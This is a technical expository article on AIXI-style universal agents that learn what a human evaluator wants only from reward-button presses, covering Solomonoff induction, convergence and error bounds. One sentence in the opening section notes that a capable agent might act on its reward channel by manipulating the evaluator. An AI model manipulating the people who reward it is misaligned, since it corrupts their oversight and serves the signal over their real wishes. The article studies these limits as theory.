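# Learning what humans want from reward signals alone: universal agents and the reward button

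## An agent whose only teacher is a reward button

A universal agent is an idealised learning system that considers every computable explanation of what it receives from the world, gives simpler explanations more weight, and plans its actions using the weighted mixture. The standard example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system tries to maximise a numerical score called the reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out the calculation that defines it. But the definition fits on one line, and researchers use it to work out what a learner could achieve with unlimited computing power.

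One way to instruct such an agent is to give a person, the evaluator, a button. In each cycle, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the evaluator presses the button and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent has no camera, no microphone and nothing to read, so the presses are all it receives. It then has to work out what it is supposed to do from the presses and its record of what it did before each one. How much it can learn about the evaluator this way depends partly on mathematics and partly on what we mean by learning what a person wants.

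### The interaction loop

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) starts with an agent and an environment that exchange messages in numbered cycles. In cycle $k$, the agent produces an action $a_k$, and the environment replies with an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. The action might be the movement of a limb or a line of text, and the observation might be a camera image. The agent and the environment may both take the whole history into account. The agent runs for a fixed number of cycles $m$, its lifetime, and its task is to make the total reward $r_1 + \dots + r_m$ as large as possible.

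The agent and the environment can both be Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each writes on a tape that the other reads, and each has a private work tape. Without the reward, one could swap the labels "agent" and "environment" without changing anything. Hutter wants the reward to break this symmetry because humans will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". The agent has to learn from the environment, while the humans may choose whether to learn from the agent. When the reward can only be 0 or 1, as with a button, Hutter interprets 1 as "good" or "correct" and 0 as "bad" or "error".

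This puts the evaluator inside the environment. The agent has no separate connection to a person. The reward part of its inputs comes through the reward channel, which consists of the evaluator, the button, the wire and the register in which the number arrives. Everything the agent learns about the evaluator comes through this channel, and a capable enough agent might also find ways to act on it, for instance by manipulating the evaluator.

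### Programs as hypotheses

An agent that knew its environment exactly would only have to search through all possible behaviours and pick the one with the highest total reward. AIXI does not know its environment, so it treats computer programs as hypotheses about it. Each program reads the agent's actions and prints the agent's inputs, which makes it a complete guess about how the world responds. One program prints a 1 whenever the action is an even number. Another prints a 1 in every seventh cycle, whatever the agent does. A very long program simulates a person holding the reward button.

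Such a person falls within the range of hypotheses if a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that, on this assumption, the computable environments include those that contain living intelligences. Evaluators who sometimes press the button by mistake cause no special difficulty, since a noisy environment amounts to a mixture of deterministic ones.

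The agent needs some way to rank its hypotheses before any evidence comes in, and for this it uses simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine $U$ (a Turing machine that can run any other machine's programs) output $x$:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program prints it. A string of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Changing the universal machine changes the complexity by at most a constant, the length of the interpreter that translates programs for one machine into programs for another. That constant can be large compared with a short history of button presses.

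Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a rule for prediction in the 1960s. If the universal machine is fed random bits from a fair coin, the chance that they form a particular program of $L$ bits is $2^{-L}$, which is the program's starting weight. A 10-bit program starts with weight 1/1024, and a 13-bit program with an eighth of that. No program is allowed to be the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1. The prior probability of a sequence is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with it. Prediction from this mixture is called Solomonoff induction.

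The rule's weights follow Occam's razor in favouring the simplest explanation. The rule also follows Epicurus, who held that one should keep every explanation that fits the facts. As *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) restates this principle for this setting, every hypothesis consistent with the observations retains positive weight in the prior.

The agent then learns by eliminating programs that contradict its history. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, sets a deterministic program's weight to zero if the program fails to reproduce the history so far, and otherwise leaves its weight unchanged. Suppose there are only three programs, with lengths of 10, 13 and 20 bits. At the start, the 10-bit program holds almost nine tenths of the total weight. If the next input contradicts it, the 13-bit program outweighs the 20-bit one by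 128 to 1, so the agent's expectations follow the 13-bit program almost entirely. The agent does not have to decide in advance which features of the world to look for. If the true environment is computable, the predictions of the full mixture converge on the true probabilities along the history the agent experiences.

### The AIXI formula

Prediction alone does not tell an agent what to do. AIXI combines Solomonoff's mixture with planning, and Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the simplest version in one line:

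$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \dots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m\,=\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum takes one complete possible history, from the first cycle to the end of the agent's life, and adds up the weights of all programs $q$ that would produce its inputs in response to its actions. Since every history begins with what has already happened, programs that contradict the past contribute nothing. The square bracket holds the reward the agent would collect in that history from the current cycle $k$ to the last cycle $m$. Each $\sum$ to the left of the bracket averages over the inputs that might arrive in one cycle, and each $\max$ chooses the agent's best action in a cycle. The two alternate because the agent will see earlier inputs before it makes later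 choices. Finally, $\arg\max$ returns the action with the highest value, and the agent performs it.

A toy case shows the alternation. An agent with a reward button has two cycles left and can go left or right in each. Two programs are consistent with its history. The first is 5 bits long and rewards only "left", and the second is 7 bits long and rewards only "right", so their weights are 4/128 and 1/128. Suppose the agent goes left. If the first program is true, it receives a press, goes left again and ends with a total reward of 2. If the second is true, it receives nothing, switches to right and ends with 1. The value of starting left is $2 \times 4/128 + 1 \times 1/128 = 9/128$. By the same reasoning, the value of starting right is $1 \times 4/128 + 2 \times 1/128 = 6/128$, so the agent goes left. Its calculation already accounts for how it will use what it learns from the first move,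 so AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring.

No computer can evaluate the formula exactly. The innermost sum runs over all programs, some of which compute forever without printing the next symbol, and no general method can tell which ones those are. Hutter described AIXI in 2012 as limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm can produce a series of provisional answers that eventually settles on the right one, but without any signal that it has. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, found that this does not hold for AIXI in general. Detecting when two actions have exactly the same value is a hard problem, and the usual definition of value over an infinite future adds another. A version that accepts any action within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best, and that defines value step by step, is limit-computable. Hutter had also constructed a bounded version, AIXI*tl*,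 which considers only programs up to length $l$ that run within time $t$ per cycle. Its computation time is of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$, which is too long for anything larger than toy problems.

AIXI is worth studying even though nobody can run it. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an upper bound on machine intelligence, and compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield a recipe for a combustion engine. AIXI does not collect the most reward in every environment, but no other agent collects more when reward is averaged across environments using Solomonoff's weights. The theory also separates the amount of data a learner needs from the amount of computation, which Hutter counts among its key ideas. This lets us study how much evidence the button presses contain without considering limits on computation.

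One flaw in the ideal is that its average depends on weights set by the choice of universal machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites the case of a "dogmatic prior", which gives so much weight to the hypothesis "depart from this one policy and you will receive zero reward forever" that the agent never departs from it, however poor the policy is. An evaluator could wait indefinitely for such an agent to do what would earn a press. Results about what a universal agent learns from a button therefore hold only for a reasonable choice of machine, and nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of "reasonable".

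### The reward-only agent

A reward-only agent is one whose only input in each cycle is the reward. Its observation is always the empty string, so the condition on the programs in the AIXI formula reduces to $U(q, a_1 \dots a_m) = r_1 \dots r_m$. The agent still remembers its own actions, so its evidence is a record of each action and whether the button was pressed after it.

Hutter uses this arrangement for sequence prediction. The agent guesses the next bit of a sequence and receives a reward of 1 if the guess is right. He leaves the observation empty because the reward already reveals the bit. An agent that guessed 1 and received no reward can conclude that the bit was 0. This works only because there are two possibilities. If an agent has to name one painter out of a hundred and the button isn't pressed, it has ruled out one name and ninety-nine remain.

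A button with two states delivers at most one bit per cycle, whereas a single camera image can contain millions. An agent that receives only rewards would not see its opponent's moves in a chess match. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, a camera and a microphone, whose reward comes partly from a teacher. Like the reward-only agent, this robot begins with essentially no knowledge of the world. It has to learn vision and language from scratch, but it can do much of this by watching and listening, whether or not the teacher rewards anything.

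Hutter illustrates what observations contribute by comparing two ways to teach an agent a relation $R$, such as which objects have which properties. In the first, the teacher shows the agent examples, such as a tree with the statement "this is a tree". Short programs that reproduce these observations must contain $R$ in some form, so the agent learns $R$ without any reward. It then needs rewards only to learn that it is rewarded for answering questions in accordance with $R$, and the information this takes does not grow with the complexity of $R$. In the second, the teacher asks questions but shows no examples, so the rewards must supply all of $R$, about $K(R)$ bits. Hutter's argument is informal and comes without a proof, but the reasoning carries over to human preferences. An agent that has read a library already has some idea of what people complain about and thank each other for, so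 a few presses of the reward button might be enough to indicate which of these things the evaluator has in mind. An agent that learns only from rewards has to build its picture of the evaluator from the presses themselves.

Hardly anyone would train a useful machine this way. The case is worth studying because it isolates what reward contributes on its own.

### Three things the agent might learn

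One of Hutter's examples is an agent that shows paintings to a certain person, hoping they will like them. Without scanning the person's brain, nobody can write down a function that specifies which paintings they like, so the agent can learn only from their verdicts. An everyday version of this example shows that "learning what the person likes" can mean several things.

Anna is looking for a picture to hang above her sofa. Every evening a screen shows her five paintings, half an hour apart, and she presses a button when she likes one. The agent that selects the paintings receives only her button presses. Over some weeks, she consistently presses the button for landscapes shown first, second or third, but never for the fourth or fifth painting, because she falls asleep in her armchair after the third.

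An agent that has found this regularity can predict every press. It may still be wrong about Anna's judgement, because she would have liked a landscape in fourth place just as much if she had been awake. Her judgement is also a poor guide to what she wants, which is a picture she will still enjoy after ten years. The landscapes please her at a glance but would bore her within a month, whereas she would have kept enjoying a small dark portrait that she passed over on the first evening.

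So there are three separate targets. The first is the probability of a button press, given any history and any next action. The second is the evaluator's verdict on each thing the agent might do, whether or not a press follows. The third is the outcome she wants, which her verdicts are supposed to serve but may misjudge. The goal pattern, which lies between the first and second targets, is the rule that links what the agent does to what the evaluator rewards while the reward channel works as intended. In Anna's case, the goal pattern is "show landscapes", and her naps interrupt the channel.

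The AIXI formula contains only the first target. Its rewards $r_k, \dots, r_m$ are the numbers that arrive in the register, and it has no term for a verdict or a wish. If the agent represents Anna's taste at all, it is because a program that includes her taste is a short way to reproduce the record of presses. A program that models a sleepy woman who likes landscapes and a program that models a woman who dislikes everything after the third painting yield the same rewards every evening, whatever the agent shows. Presses of this kind can therefore never rule out one program and keep the other, and the agent has no reason to prefer either program except its length.

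Given a record of actions and button presses, and weights that favour short programs, how precisely does the mixture determine each of the three targets, and how many presses does that take? What must be true of the evaluator and the reward channel for the answer to hold?

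## How button presses reveal a pattern

A universal agent learns from button presses as it would from a camera or a thermometer, by keeping the programs that reproduce its record and dropping those that don't. This is easiest to follow when the evaluator has a fixed pattern in mind and presses the button whenever the agent's action fits it. The agent can then identify the pattern completely within a few cycles. But one extra hypothesis is enough to prevent this, even though the agent still receives every press it could.

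### Reward as one more input

Many game-playing programs contain a scoring function that their designers wrote. A basic chess program adds up the values of the pieces on each side, and it can do this for any position, including ones that have never come up in a game. AIXI has no such function. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, treat each input as a pair consisting of an observation and a reward. In their general framework, an agent has a utility function that assigns a value to every history, but for an agent that learns from external rewards, this function simply returns the reward it just received. To work out what an untried action would be worth, the agent therefore has to predict what reward would follow.

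The scoring rule is therefore part of the unknown environment, so AIXI starts out uncertain about both how the world behaves and what earns reward. Genewein and colleagues describe its prior as covering computable reward functions as well as computable environments. For a reward-only agent, each program in the mixture amounts to a complete rule that determines when the button is pressed.

An error in a hand-written scoring function remains however many games the program plays. AIXI instead predicts what earns reward, so the next few button presses may correct a wrong prediction.

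### Guessing a hidden sequence

In Hutter's sequence-prediction task, the reward-only agent can work out each hidden bit from its guess and the reward. It learns as much from a wrong guess as from a right one, so it gains nothing by guessing badly on purpose. Hutter points out that if the agent knew the probabilities behind the sequence, it would earn the most reward over its whole life by guessing the more likely bit each time.

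Suppose the agent prints A or B instead of a bit, and the evaluator presses the button whenever the letter matches the next one in a chosen pattern. For simplicity, let the agent consider only four patterns, with program lengths invented for this example. "Always A" and "always B" take 2 bits each, which gives each a starting weight of 8/32. "ABAB..." takes 3 bits and has a weight of 4/32, and "AABAAB..." takes 5 bits and has a weight of 1/32. The evaluator has chosen "AABAAB...", the pattern the agent considers least likely.

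Three of the four patterns begin with A, and together they hold 13 of the 21 parts of weight, so the agent prints A. The evaluator presses the button, which rules out "always B" and leaves "always A", "ABAB..." and "AAB repeating" with weights in the ratio 8 to 4 to 1. The second letter is A in both "always A" and "AAB repeating", which hold 9 of the remaining 13 parts, so the agent prints A again. A second press rules out "ABAB...", and the agent now gives "always A" a probability of 8/9. It prints a third A, but the evaluator does not press the button. This rules out "always A", so the agent is certain that the pattern is "AAB repeating".

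| Pattern | At the start | After A and a press | After A and a press | After A and no press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 8/21 | 8/13 | 8/9 | 0 |
| Always B | 8/21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ABAB... | 4/21 | 4/13 | 0 | 0 |
| AAB repeating | 1/21 | 1/13 | 1/9 | 1 |

From here on, the agent continues the pattern correctly and earns a press every cycle. The missing press changed its beliefs the most because it eliminated a hypothesis that held eight ninths of the probability.

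Each step follows Bayes' rule. Aslanides and colleagues write it as an instruction for updating the weight $w_\nu$ of each hypothesis $\nu$ when an input $e$ arrives:

$$w_\nu \leftarrow w_\nu \cdot \frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $\nu(e)$ is the probability of the input under that hypothesis, and $\xi(e)$ is its probability under the whole mixture. The first press had probability 1 under "always A" and 13/21 under the mixture, so the weight of "always A" rose from 8/21 to 8/13.

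The same formula works for an evaluator who makes mistakes, though the agent learns more slowly. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that an unlikely input lowers the agent's belief in a random environment without refuting it. Suppose the evaluator errs at random in one cycle out of ten, and the agent knows this. Consider only the patterns "always A" and "AAB repeating", which start at odds of 8 to 1. The first two presses don't change the odds. The missing third press has a probability of 1/10 under "always A" and 9/10 under "AAB repeating", so the odds move to 8 to 9, and the agent gives AAB a probability of 9/17. Cycles 4 and 5 don't change the odds either, since both patterns call for an A. In cycle 6 the agent prints B, and a press raises the probability of AAB to 81/89, or about 91 per cent.

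### Full reward without the goal pattern

In the example, the evaluator rewards exactly one of the two letters in each cycle under every hypothesis. A universal agent has no reason to assume this, and its mixture also contains programs that reward both letters or neither. We therefore add a fifth rule, "press the button whatever the agent prints", with a weight of 8/32, and let the true rule be "always A".

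The agent again starts with A, because the rules that reward an A in the first cycle have 21 of the 29 parts of weight, and those that reward a B have only 16 (the new rule is in both groups). The next three presses eliminate "always B", "ABAB..." and "AAB repeating" in turn. This leaves "always A" and "press whatever the agent prints", each with a probability of one half. Printing A is now certain to bring a press, while printing B has only a one-half chance, so the agent prints A for the rest of its life. It earns the highest possible reward but never learns whether the evaluator would reward B too.

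Looking further ahead doesn't change this. Printing B once would distinguish the two rules, because a press would refute "always A" and a missing press would refute "press whatever the agent prints". But the agent only maximizes presses, and printing A guarantees one under either rule. Testing B would lose half a press on average, and the agent could never make up the loss.

The agent that prints A has planned ahead and correctly found that it has nothing to gain from experimenting. Hutter uses another small example to show how a short-sighted agent differs. An agent chooses repeatedly between two options and aims for low scores. Each option has a fixed score of 1, 2, 3 or 4, and all combinations are equally likely. The agent tries one option and scores 2. The other has an average score of 2.5, so an agent that considers only the next cycle will stay with the first option for ever. But the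 untried option has a one in four chance of scoring 1, which would lower the score by a point in every later cycle. Trying it once raises the score by half a point on average, so the experiment lowers the expected total if more than two cycles remain after it.

The fifth rule, "press whatever the agent prints", also changes what the agent can learn from a missing press. With only four patterns, the agent could conclude after the first cycle that the evaluator's letter was A, whether it had printed A and got a press or printed B and got none. With the fifth rule added, a press after A is consistent with that rule, but a missing press after B refutes it. This asymmetry is one reason Hutter finds AIXI harder to analyse as a sequence predictor than plain Solomonoff induction. AIXI doesn't know in advance that its task is to match a sequence, so it has to learn this from the rewards as well.

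An unbroken run of presses can never refute a rule that rewards everything. Suppose the agent that chooses Anna's paintings begins with landscapes and gets three presses every evening, the most it can get before she falls asleep. "She likes landscapes" and "she likes any painting" fit this record equally well. The agent could show her only landscapes for years, following the goal pattern perfectly, without finding out which of the two it is.

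### Convergence along the path taken

The agent's predictions converge on the truth because the mixture's total error is limited. In the AAB example, the agent gave the three results that occurred probabilities of 13/21, 9/13 and 1/9. Their product is 1/21, which is the share of belief that "AAB repeating" had at the start. The product could not have been smaller, because the probability that the mixture gives to a record is at least the true rule's starting share multiplied by the probability of the record under that rule. If the agent kept giving low probabilities to what actually happens, the product would eventually fall below this floor, so the agent's predictions have to improve.

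With the fifth rule added, the agent gave the three presses probabilities of 21/29, 17/21 and 16/17. Their product is 16/29, the combined starting share of the two rules that survive. The agent will never make another wrong prediction about the letter it prints, although it still gives half of its belief to a false rule.

The argument extends to environments with randomness. Hutter states that if the true probabilities are computable, the squared difference between them and the mixture's predictions, summed over all cycles, has a finite expected value. The difference therefore shrinks to zero with probability 1. The actions, which Hutter calls "pure spectators", do not affect this reasoning because both the true probabilities and the mixture are conditioned on them. The result compares the two only for the actions the agent actually takes.

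*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) reaches the same kind of result by imagining an outside observer who knows how the agent chooses its actions, sees each action and input, and predicts the sequence they form. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins guarantees that a Bayesian observer's predictions approach the true probabilities, even for events far in the future, provided that the truth is among the observer's hypotheses. The observer has the same beliefs about the environment as the agent. But the sequence contains only what this agent did and what happened next, so if the agent never prints B, the observer doesn't see how the evaluator responds to it.

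Leike's thesis uses this to show that the agent learns the value of its own policy, which is the total reward it can expect from following that policy, with later rewards possibly counting for less. The thesis puts both rewards and values on a scale from 0 to 1, and on this scale an error in the value cannot be larger than the error in the probabilities used to calculate it. *Exploration Potential* (2016) points out that the agent's model of the environment still need not converge to the truth, and that the agent may never learn the value of the best policy.

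To act as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start, AIXI would need accurate predictions for the alternatives too. Hutter calls an environment uniform if the error for any alternative action $a'$ stays within a constant multiple of the error for the action $a$ that the agent takes:

$$|\mu(r' \mid a') - \xi(r' \mid a')| < c \cdot |\mu(r \mid a) - \xi(r \mid a)|$$

Here $\mu$ is the true probability, $\xi$ is the mixture's prediction, and both depend on the history so far. In the example with five rules, the agent's error ends up at zero for A and one half for B, so no constant $c$ is large enough. Hutter concedes that some relevant environments are not uniform. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that AIXI does not come to act optimally in every computable environment, contrary to what researchers once conjectured. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes the typical failure,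 in which the agent at some point decides that its current policy is good enough and that further exploration is not worthwhile.

The guarantee about predicting Anna's presses covers only her responses to what the agent actually shows her, even though predicting them seemed the most modest of the three things an agent might learn about her. What she would have done if the agent had chosen differently remains open unless the agent happens to try the alternative or short programs that fit the record also happen to predict it correctly.

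### Why a yes-or-no button is enough

Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, finds that a Bayesian agent learns just as well in the limit from an evaluator who can only press or not press a button as from one who can give marks out of ten.

One way to replace grades with presses is to use the grade as a probability. If $\mu(r \mid h, a)$ is the probability that the evaluator gives grade $r$, between 0 and 1, after history $h$ and action $a$, the probability of a press is

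$$P(\text{press} \mid h, a) = \sum_r r \cdot \mu(r \mid h, a)$$

For a painting that Anna would grade at 0.7, she presses the button in seven out of ten showings on average. The expected reward is the same as before, but learning the grade takes longer. After a hundred showings, the share of presses is typically still off by about 0.05, whereas a single grade would have given the exact number. The error shrinks towards zero with more showings.

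A universal agent can learn this pattern without any added mechanism. Someone who presses a button with computable probabilities is a computable environment, so the agent's mixture over yes-or-no environments already includes them. Catt proves that this mixture always assigns a record at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. The floor of 1/21 in the AAB example was an instance of this property, which is also why the predictions converge.

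Catt proves that a policy has exactly the same value under presses as under grades if neither the environment's later behaviour nor the policy depends on earlier rewards. The agent would therefore rank such policies in the same order under either signal. The condition on the environment holds in the standard models of reinforcement learning, such as Markov decision processes, in which the next input depends only on the current state and action.

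It fails in some other environments, and Catt constructs an example. The first grade can be 0, 1/2 or 1, and it determines how often the agent is rewarded afterwards. After a 0, the agent receives a reward of 1 in every later cycle. After a 1/2, it receives 1 in two thirds of later cycles on average, and after a 1, in only one third. If the record can show only a press or no press, at least two of the three first grades must look the same, although they lead to different futures. No binary environment can then give the exact value after each of the three grades. Catt leaves open whether one could come close.

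For the presses to convey the grades, the evaluator must also press more often for better actions, which real people may not do. Suppose Anna presses the button for every painting that she would grade above 0.5. Then a painting she grades 0.6 and one she grades 0.9 get the same response every time. However many presses the agent sees, it can't learn which of the two she prefers, even if it predicts her presses perfectly.

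She could avoid this by writing each grade in binary over several cycles, with a press for 1 and no press for 0. Catt points out that because the agent adds up the presses, a worse grade can earn more than a better one. In three binary digits, 4 is 100 and 3 is 011, so a grade of 3 earns two presses and a grade of 4 earns only one. The problem arises because the presses both carry information about the grade and are what the agent is trying to collect. Catt's remedy is to make each digit count half as much as the one before it in the agent's total.

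### Evaluators that a program can describe

All these results assume that some program could compute when the evaluator presses the button, or at least the probability of a press given the history so far. Hutter makes no other assumption about the environment.

The assumption allows a great deal of human inconsistency. The evaluator's taste may change, a press today may depend on something the agent did a year ago, and individual lapses may be completely random. Hutter distinguishes the complexity of the inputs from the complexity of the rules behind them. Each random lapse makes the inputs more complex, but the rules can remain simple. A very short program can compute the probabilities of a thousand coin tosses, even though the results themselves have no short description.

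Leike's thesis gives a physical reason to accept the assumption. Current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and a system of finite volume and energy, such as a person with a button, can hold only a finite amount of information and change state only finitely often per second. This is evidence that a suitable program exists, but the program may not be short. A program that simulated the evaluator atom by atom would be extremely long, so it would start with a tiny weight, and the number of presses the agent needs depends on this weight.

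The theory does not cover an evaluator more powerful than any computer. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) discusses two AIXI agents that interact with each other. Since no program can compute what AIXI does, neither agent is a computable environment for the other, and the guarantee of convergence does not apply. This is a problem for theories of many interacting agents, but not for an agent whose rewards come from a human pressing a button.

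For agents that people can build, a more practical worry is that none of their hypotheses fits the evaluator exactly. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) replaces the mixture over all programs with a smaller class of models that a computer can handle, and gives a convergence result that depends on how far the best model in the class is from the truth. This gap is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of the record and its probability under the model. If the gap stays below a fixed limit however long the interaction lasts, the agent's predictions still converge quickly. If it keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of cycles, they converge only on average, so large errors may recur, but in an ever smaller share of cycles.

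Suppose Anna's taste sometimes changes in ways none of the agent's models predicts, and the best model recovers each time after a limited number of errors. If the changes become increasingly rare, the average error still falls to zero. If her taste changes every month for as long as the agent runs, the gap grows in proportion to the number of cycles, and the theorem no longer guarantees convergence.

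## How many presses it takes

The mixture of programs always gives the actual record of presses at least a fixed share of its true probability. In the AAB example this share was 1/21. For a mixture over all programs it is about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $\mu$ is the true rule behind the presses and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The rule includes everything that decides whether a press arrives, so Anna's taste and her naps both add to $K(\mu)$.

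The number of presses an agent needs can depend mildly or extremely on this length. Suppose the rule takes 1,000 bits to write down and involves no chance. An agent that watches a sequence of bits produced by such a rule, and guesses each bit in advance, makes at most about 1,000 wrong guesses. If the agent learns only from rewards for its own guesses, the best limit Hutter could prove on its wrong guesses has about 300 digits.

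### Solomonoff's bound

We start with the observer, who sees one bit after another and cannot influence them. Let $\mu_t$ be the true probability that the next bit is 0, given the bits so far, and $\xi_t$ the probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives it. Hutter states Solomonoff's central result as follows, leaving aside a constant that does not depend on $\mu$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[(\xi_t - \mu_t)^2\big] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\, K(\mu)$$

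The left side adds up the expected squared errors over all time, and the right side is finite for every computable rule.

The proof is short when the rule involves no chance. If the mixture gave probability $a$ to the bit that came, its squared error was $(1-a)^2$, which is at most $-\frac{1}{2}\ln a$. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the product of these probabilities, and that product is at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The same reasoning applies to the AAB example, where the agent's three errors were 8/21, 4/13 and 8/9. Their squares add up to 1.03, and the bound is $\frac{1}{2}\ln 21$, or 1.52.

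For a rule of 1,000 bits, the sum is at most about 347. Each cycle with an expected error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to it, so there can be at most about 34,700 such cycles. At most about 430 cycles can have an expected error above 0.9.

Counting wrong guesses gives a simpler picture. If an observer always guesses the more likely bit, the programs that predict that bit hold at least half of the remaining weight, so the observer can discard at least half after each wrong guess. After $n$ wrong guesses, at most $2^{-n}$ of the weight is left. The true program never loses its weight of $2^{-K}$, so $n$ cannot exceed $K$. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, call this the best one can expect with two symbols, since the observer learns at most one bit about the rule in each cycle.

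Random lapses lead to more wrong guesses, but even an observer who knew the rule would make most of them. If such an observer is expected to make $L$ wrong guesses, the universal predictor is expected to make at most $2\ln 2 \cdot K + 2\sqrt{L \ln 2 \cdot K}$ more. Suppose the bits follow a 1,000-bit rule, except that one in ten is flipped at random. Over a million cycles, the observer makes about 100,000 wrong guesses, and the universal predictor makes at most about 18,000 more, or 1.8 per cent of the cycles. Over a hundred million cycles, the excess is below 0.2 per cent.

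### When the errors fall

The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. An observer could predict perfectly for a year and then make several mistakes in a row. Simpler models allow more to be said about timing. If Anna pressed the button with the same unknown probability every time, an estimate based on $n$ showings would typically be off by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so one could work out in advance how many showings give a desired accuracy. Chernov and colleagues note that the universality of Solomonoff's mixture rules out useful statements of this kind about a particular cycle.

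The mixture predicts worse at some times than at others. According to *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, the probability it gives to a wrong bit in cycle $t$ is at least about $2^{-K(t)}$, even if the sequence has always followed a simple rule. This is because adding a description of $t$ to the program for the true rule can turn it into a program for "the same rule until cycle $t$, then the opposite". Since 1,000,000 has a shorter description than 740,291, a universal predictor gives more probability to Anna's taste changing after exactly a million paintings than after 740,291.

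So an evaluator cannot set in advance a number of cycles after which the agent will certainly have understood. A long run without mistakes is good evidence that it has, but only someone who knew $K(\mu)$ could tell how many more mistakes it might make.

### Earning the presses

Hutter proves that the reward-only agent in his sequence-prediction task makes at most a constant times $2^K$ errors, but only if the sequence is deterministic and the agent looks just one cycle ahead. This limit is far weaker than the limit of about $K$ errors one would expect. The agent seems to be in the same position as the observer, since its guess and the reward together reveal each bit.

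The key step of the proof in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) is that each error removes at least a fixed amount of weight. Suppose the agent prints A although B was correct. It chose A because the programs that reward A held at least as much weight as those that reward B. The programs that reward B include the true one, so both groups held at least about $2^{-K}$. The missing press eliminates every program that rewards A, and the total weight was at most 1, so the agent can make at most about $2^K$ errors.

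The halving argument fails here because the agent does not know that exactly one letter earns a press. For example, programs that reward neither letter might hold 90 per cent of the weight, programs that reward only A 6 per cent, and programs that reward only B 4 per cent. If the agent prints A and receives no press, it can discard only the 6 per cent that predicted one. An observer who guessed wrongly would have discarded at least half the weight.

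For a rule of 20 bits, the observer makes at most about 20 errors, while the proven limit for the reward-only agent is about a million.

Hutter does not believe that AIXI is this slow. He conjectures a limit proportional to $K$, and says he has "the strong feeling (but only weak arguments)" that one exists. One argument is that the formula for the agent's choice closely resembles the formula for Solomonoff prediction. The other is that he tried and failed to construct a sequence on which the agent makes more errors than a multiple of $K$. The conjecture is also intuitively plausible, because the first press refutes all programs that never reward anything, and as the agent learns that one letter or the other is always correct, a missing press should become as informative as a press. But nobody has shown that this happens quickly enough for every sequence. *Open Problems in Universal Induction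 & Intelligence* still listed the question in 2009, when the only progress was a weak result in a very restricted setting, and it appears to be unsettled.

### One right answer among many

With more than two possible actions, the exponential number can be unavoidable. Hutter considers a task in which one action always earns a reward and every other action earns nothing. If there are $N$ equally complex candidates for the right action, then whatever order an agent tries them in, the right one may come last, and the agent then fails $N-1$ times. Describing the right action takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, so the number of failures is of the order of $2^K$. This holds for every possible agent because the limit comes from the feedback.

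This is consistent with Solomonoff's bound, which also applies to AIXI's predictions of its rewards along the path it takes, because the agent can predict its failures very well. With 1,024 equally likely candidates, it expects the first attempt to fail with probability 1023/1024. If the correct action comes last, its squared errors over all 1,023 failures add up to less than 0.65. The agent can therefore predict its rewards accurately without knowing which action would get the button pressed.

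How the evaluator divides up the task therefore matters as much as the task's complexity. Suppose the agent must find a secret code of 20 binary digits. If it enters the whole code at once and receives a press only when every digit is right, it may need about a million attempts. If it enters one digit at a time and the evaluator presses for each correct digit, it makes at most 20 errors, provided it knows that each digit is either 0 or 1. A missing press rules out only one code in the first case, but half of the remaining codes in the second. For a game such as chess, Hutter suggests that the evaluator reward roughly the better half of the agent's moves and raise the standard as the agent improves, because this makes each verdict as informative as possible.

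An agent can lose an unlimited amount of reward even when the rule behind the rewards is very simple. In another of Hutter's examples, the agent chooses between two actions in its first cycle. One leads to a reward in every later cycle and the other to no reward ever again, and the agent can't know which is which. The two possible environments differ by a single bit, but any fixed first choice loses all later reward in one of them. An evaluator who gives up on the agent for good after one bad answer would be an environment of this kind. Hutter thinks it fairer to count wrong decisions, judging each from the agent's situation at the time, so that a wrong first choice counts as one error. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, reports that rapid convergence to optimal behaviour, comparable to Solomonoff's result for prediction, is impossible for AIXI in some settings and an open question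 in others.

An agent that has to find one right action among $N$ may fail up to $N-1$ times. Each failure counts as a wrong decision, because an agent that knew the right action would choose it at once. So even the number of wrong decisions can grow exponentially with $K$, unless the task has a more helpful structure, like the code entered digit by digit.

### Verdicts alone, or examples first

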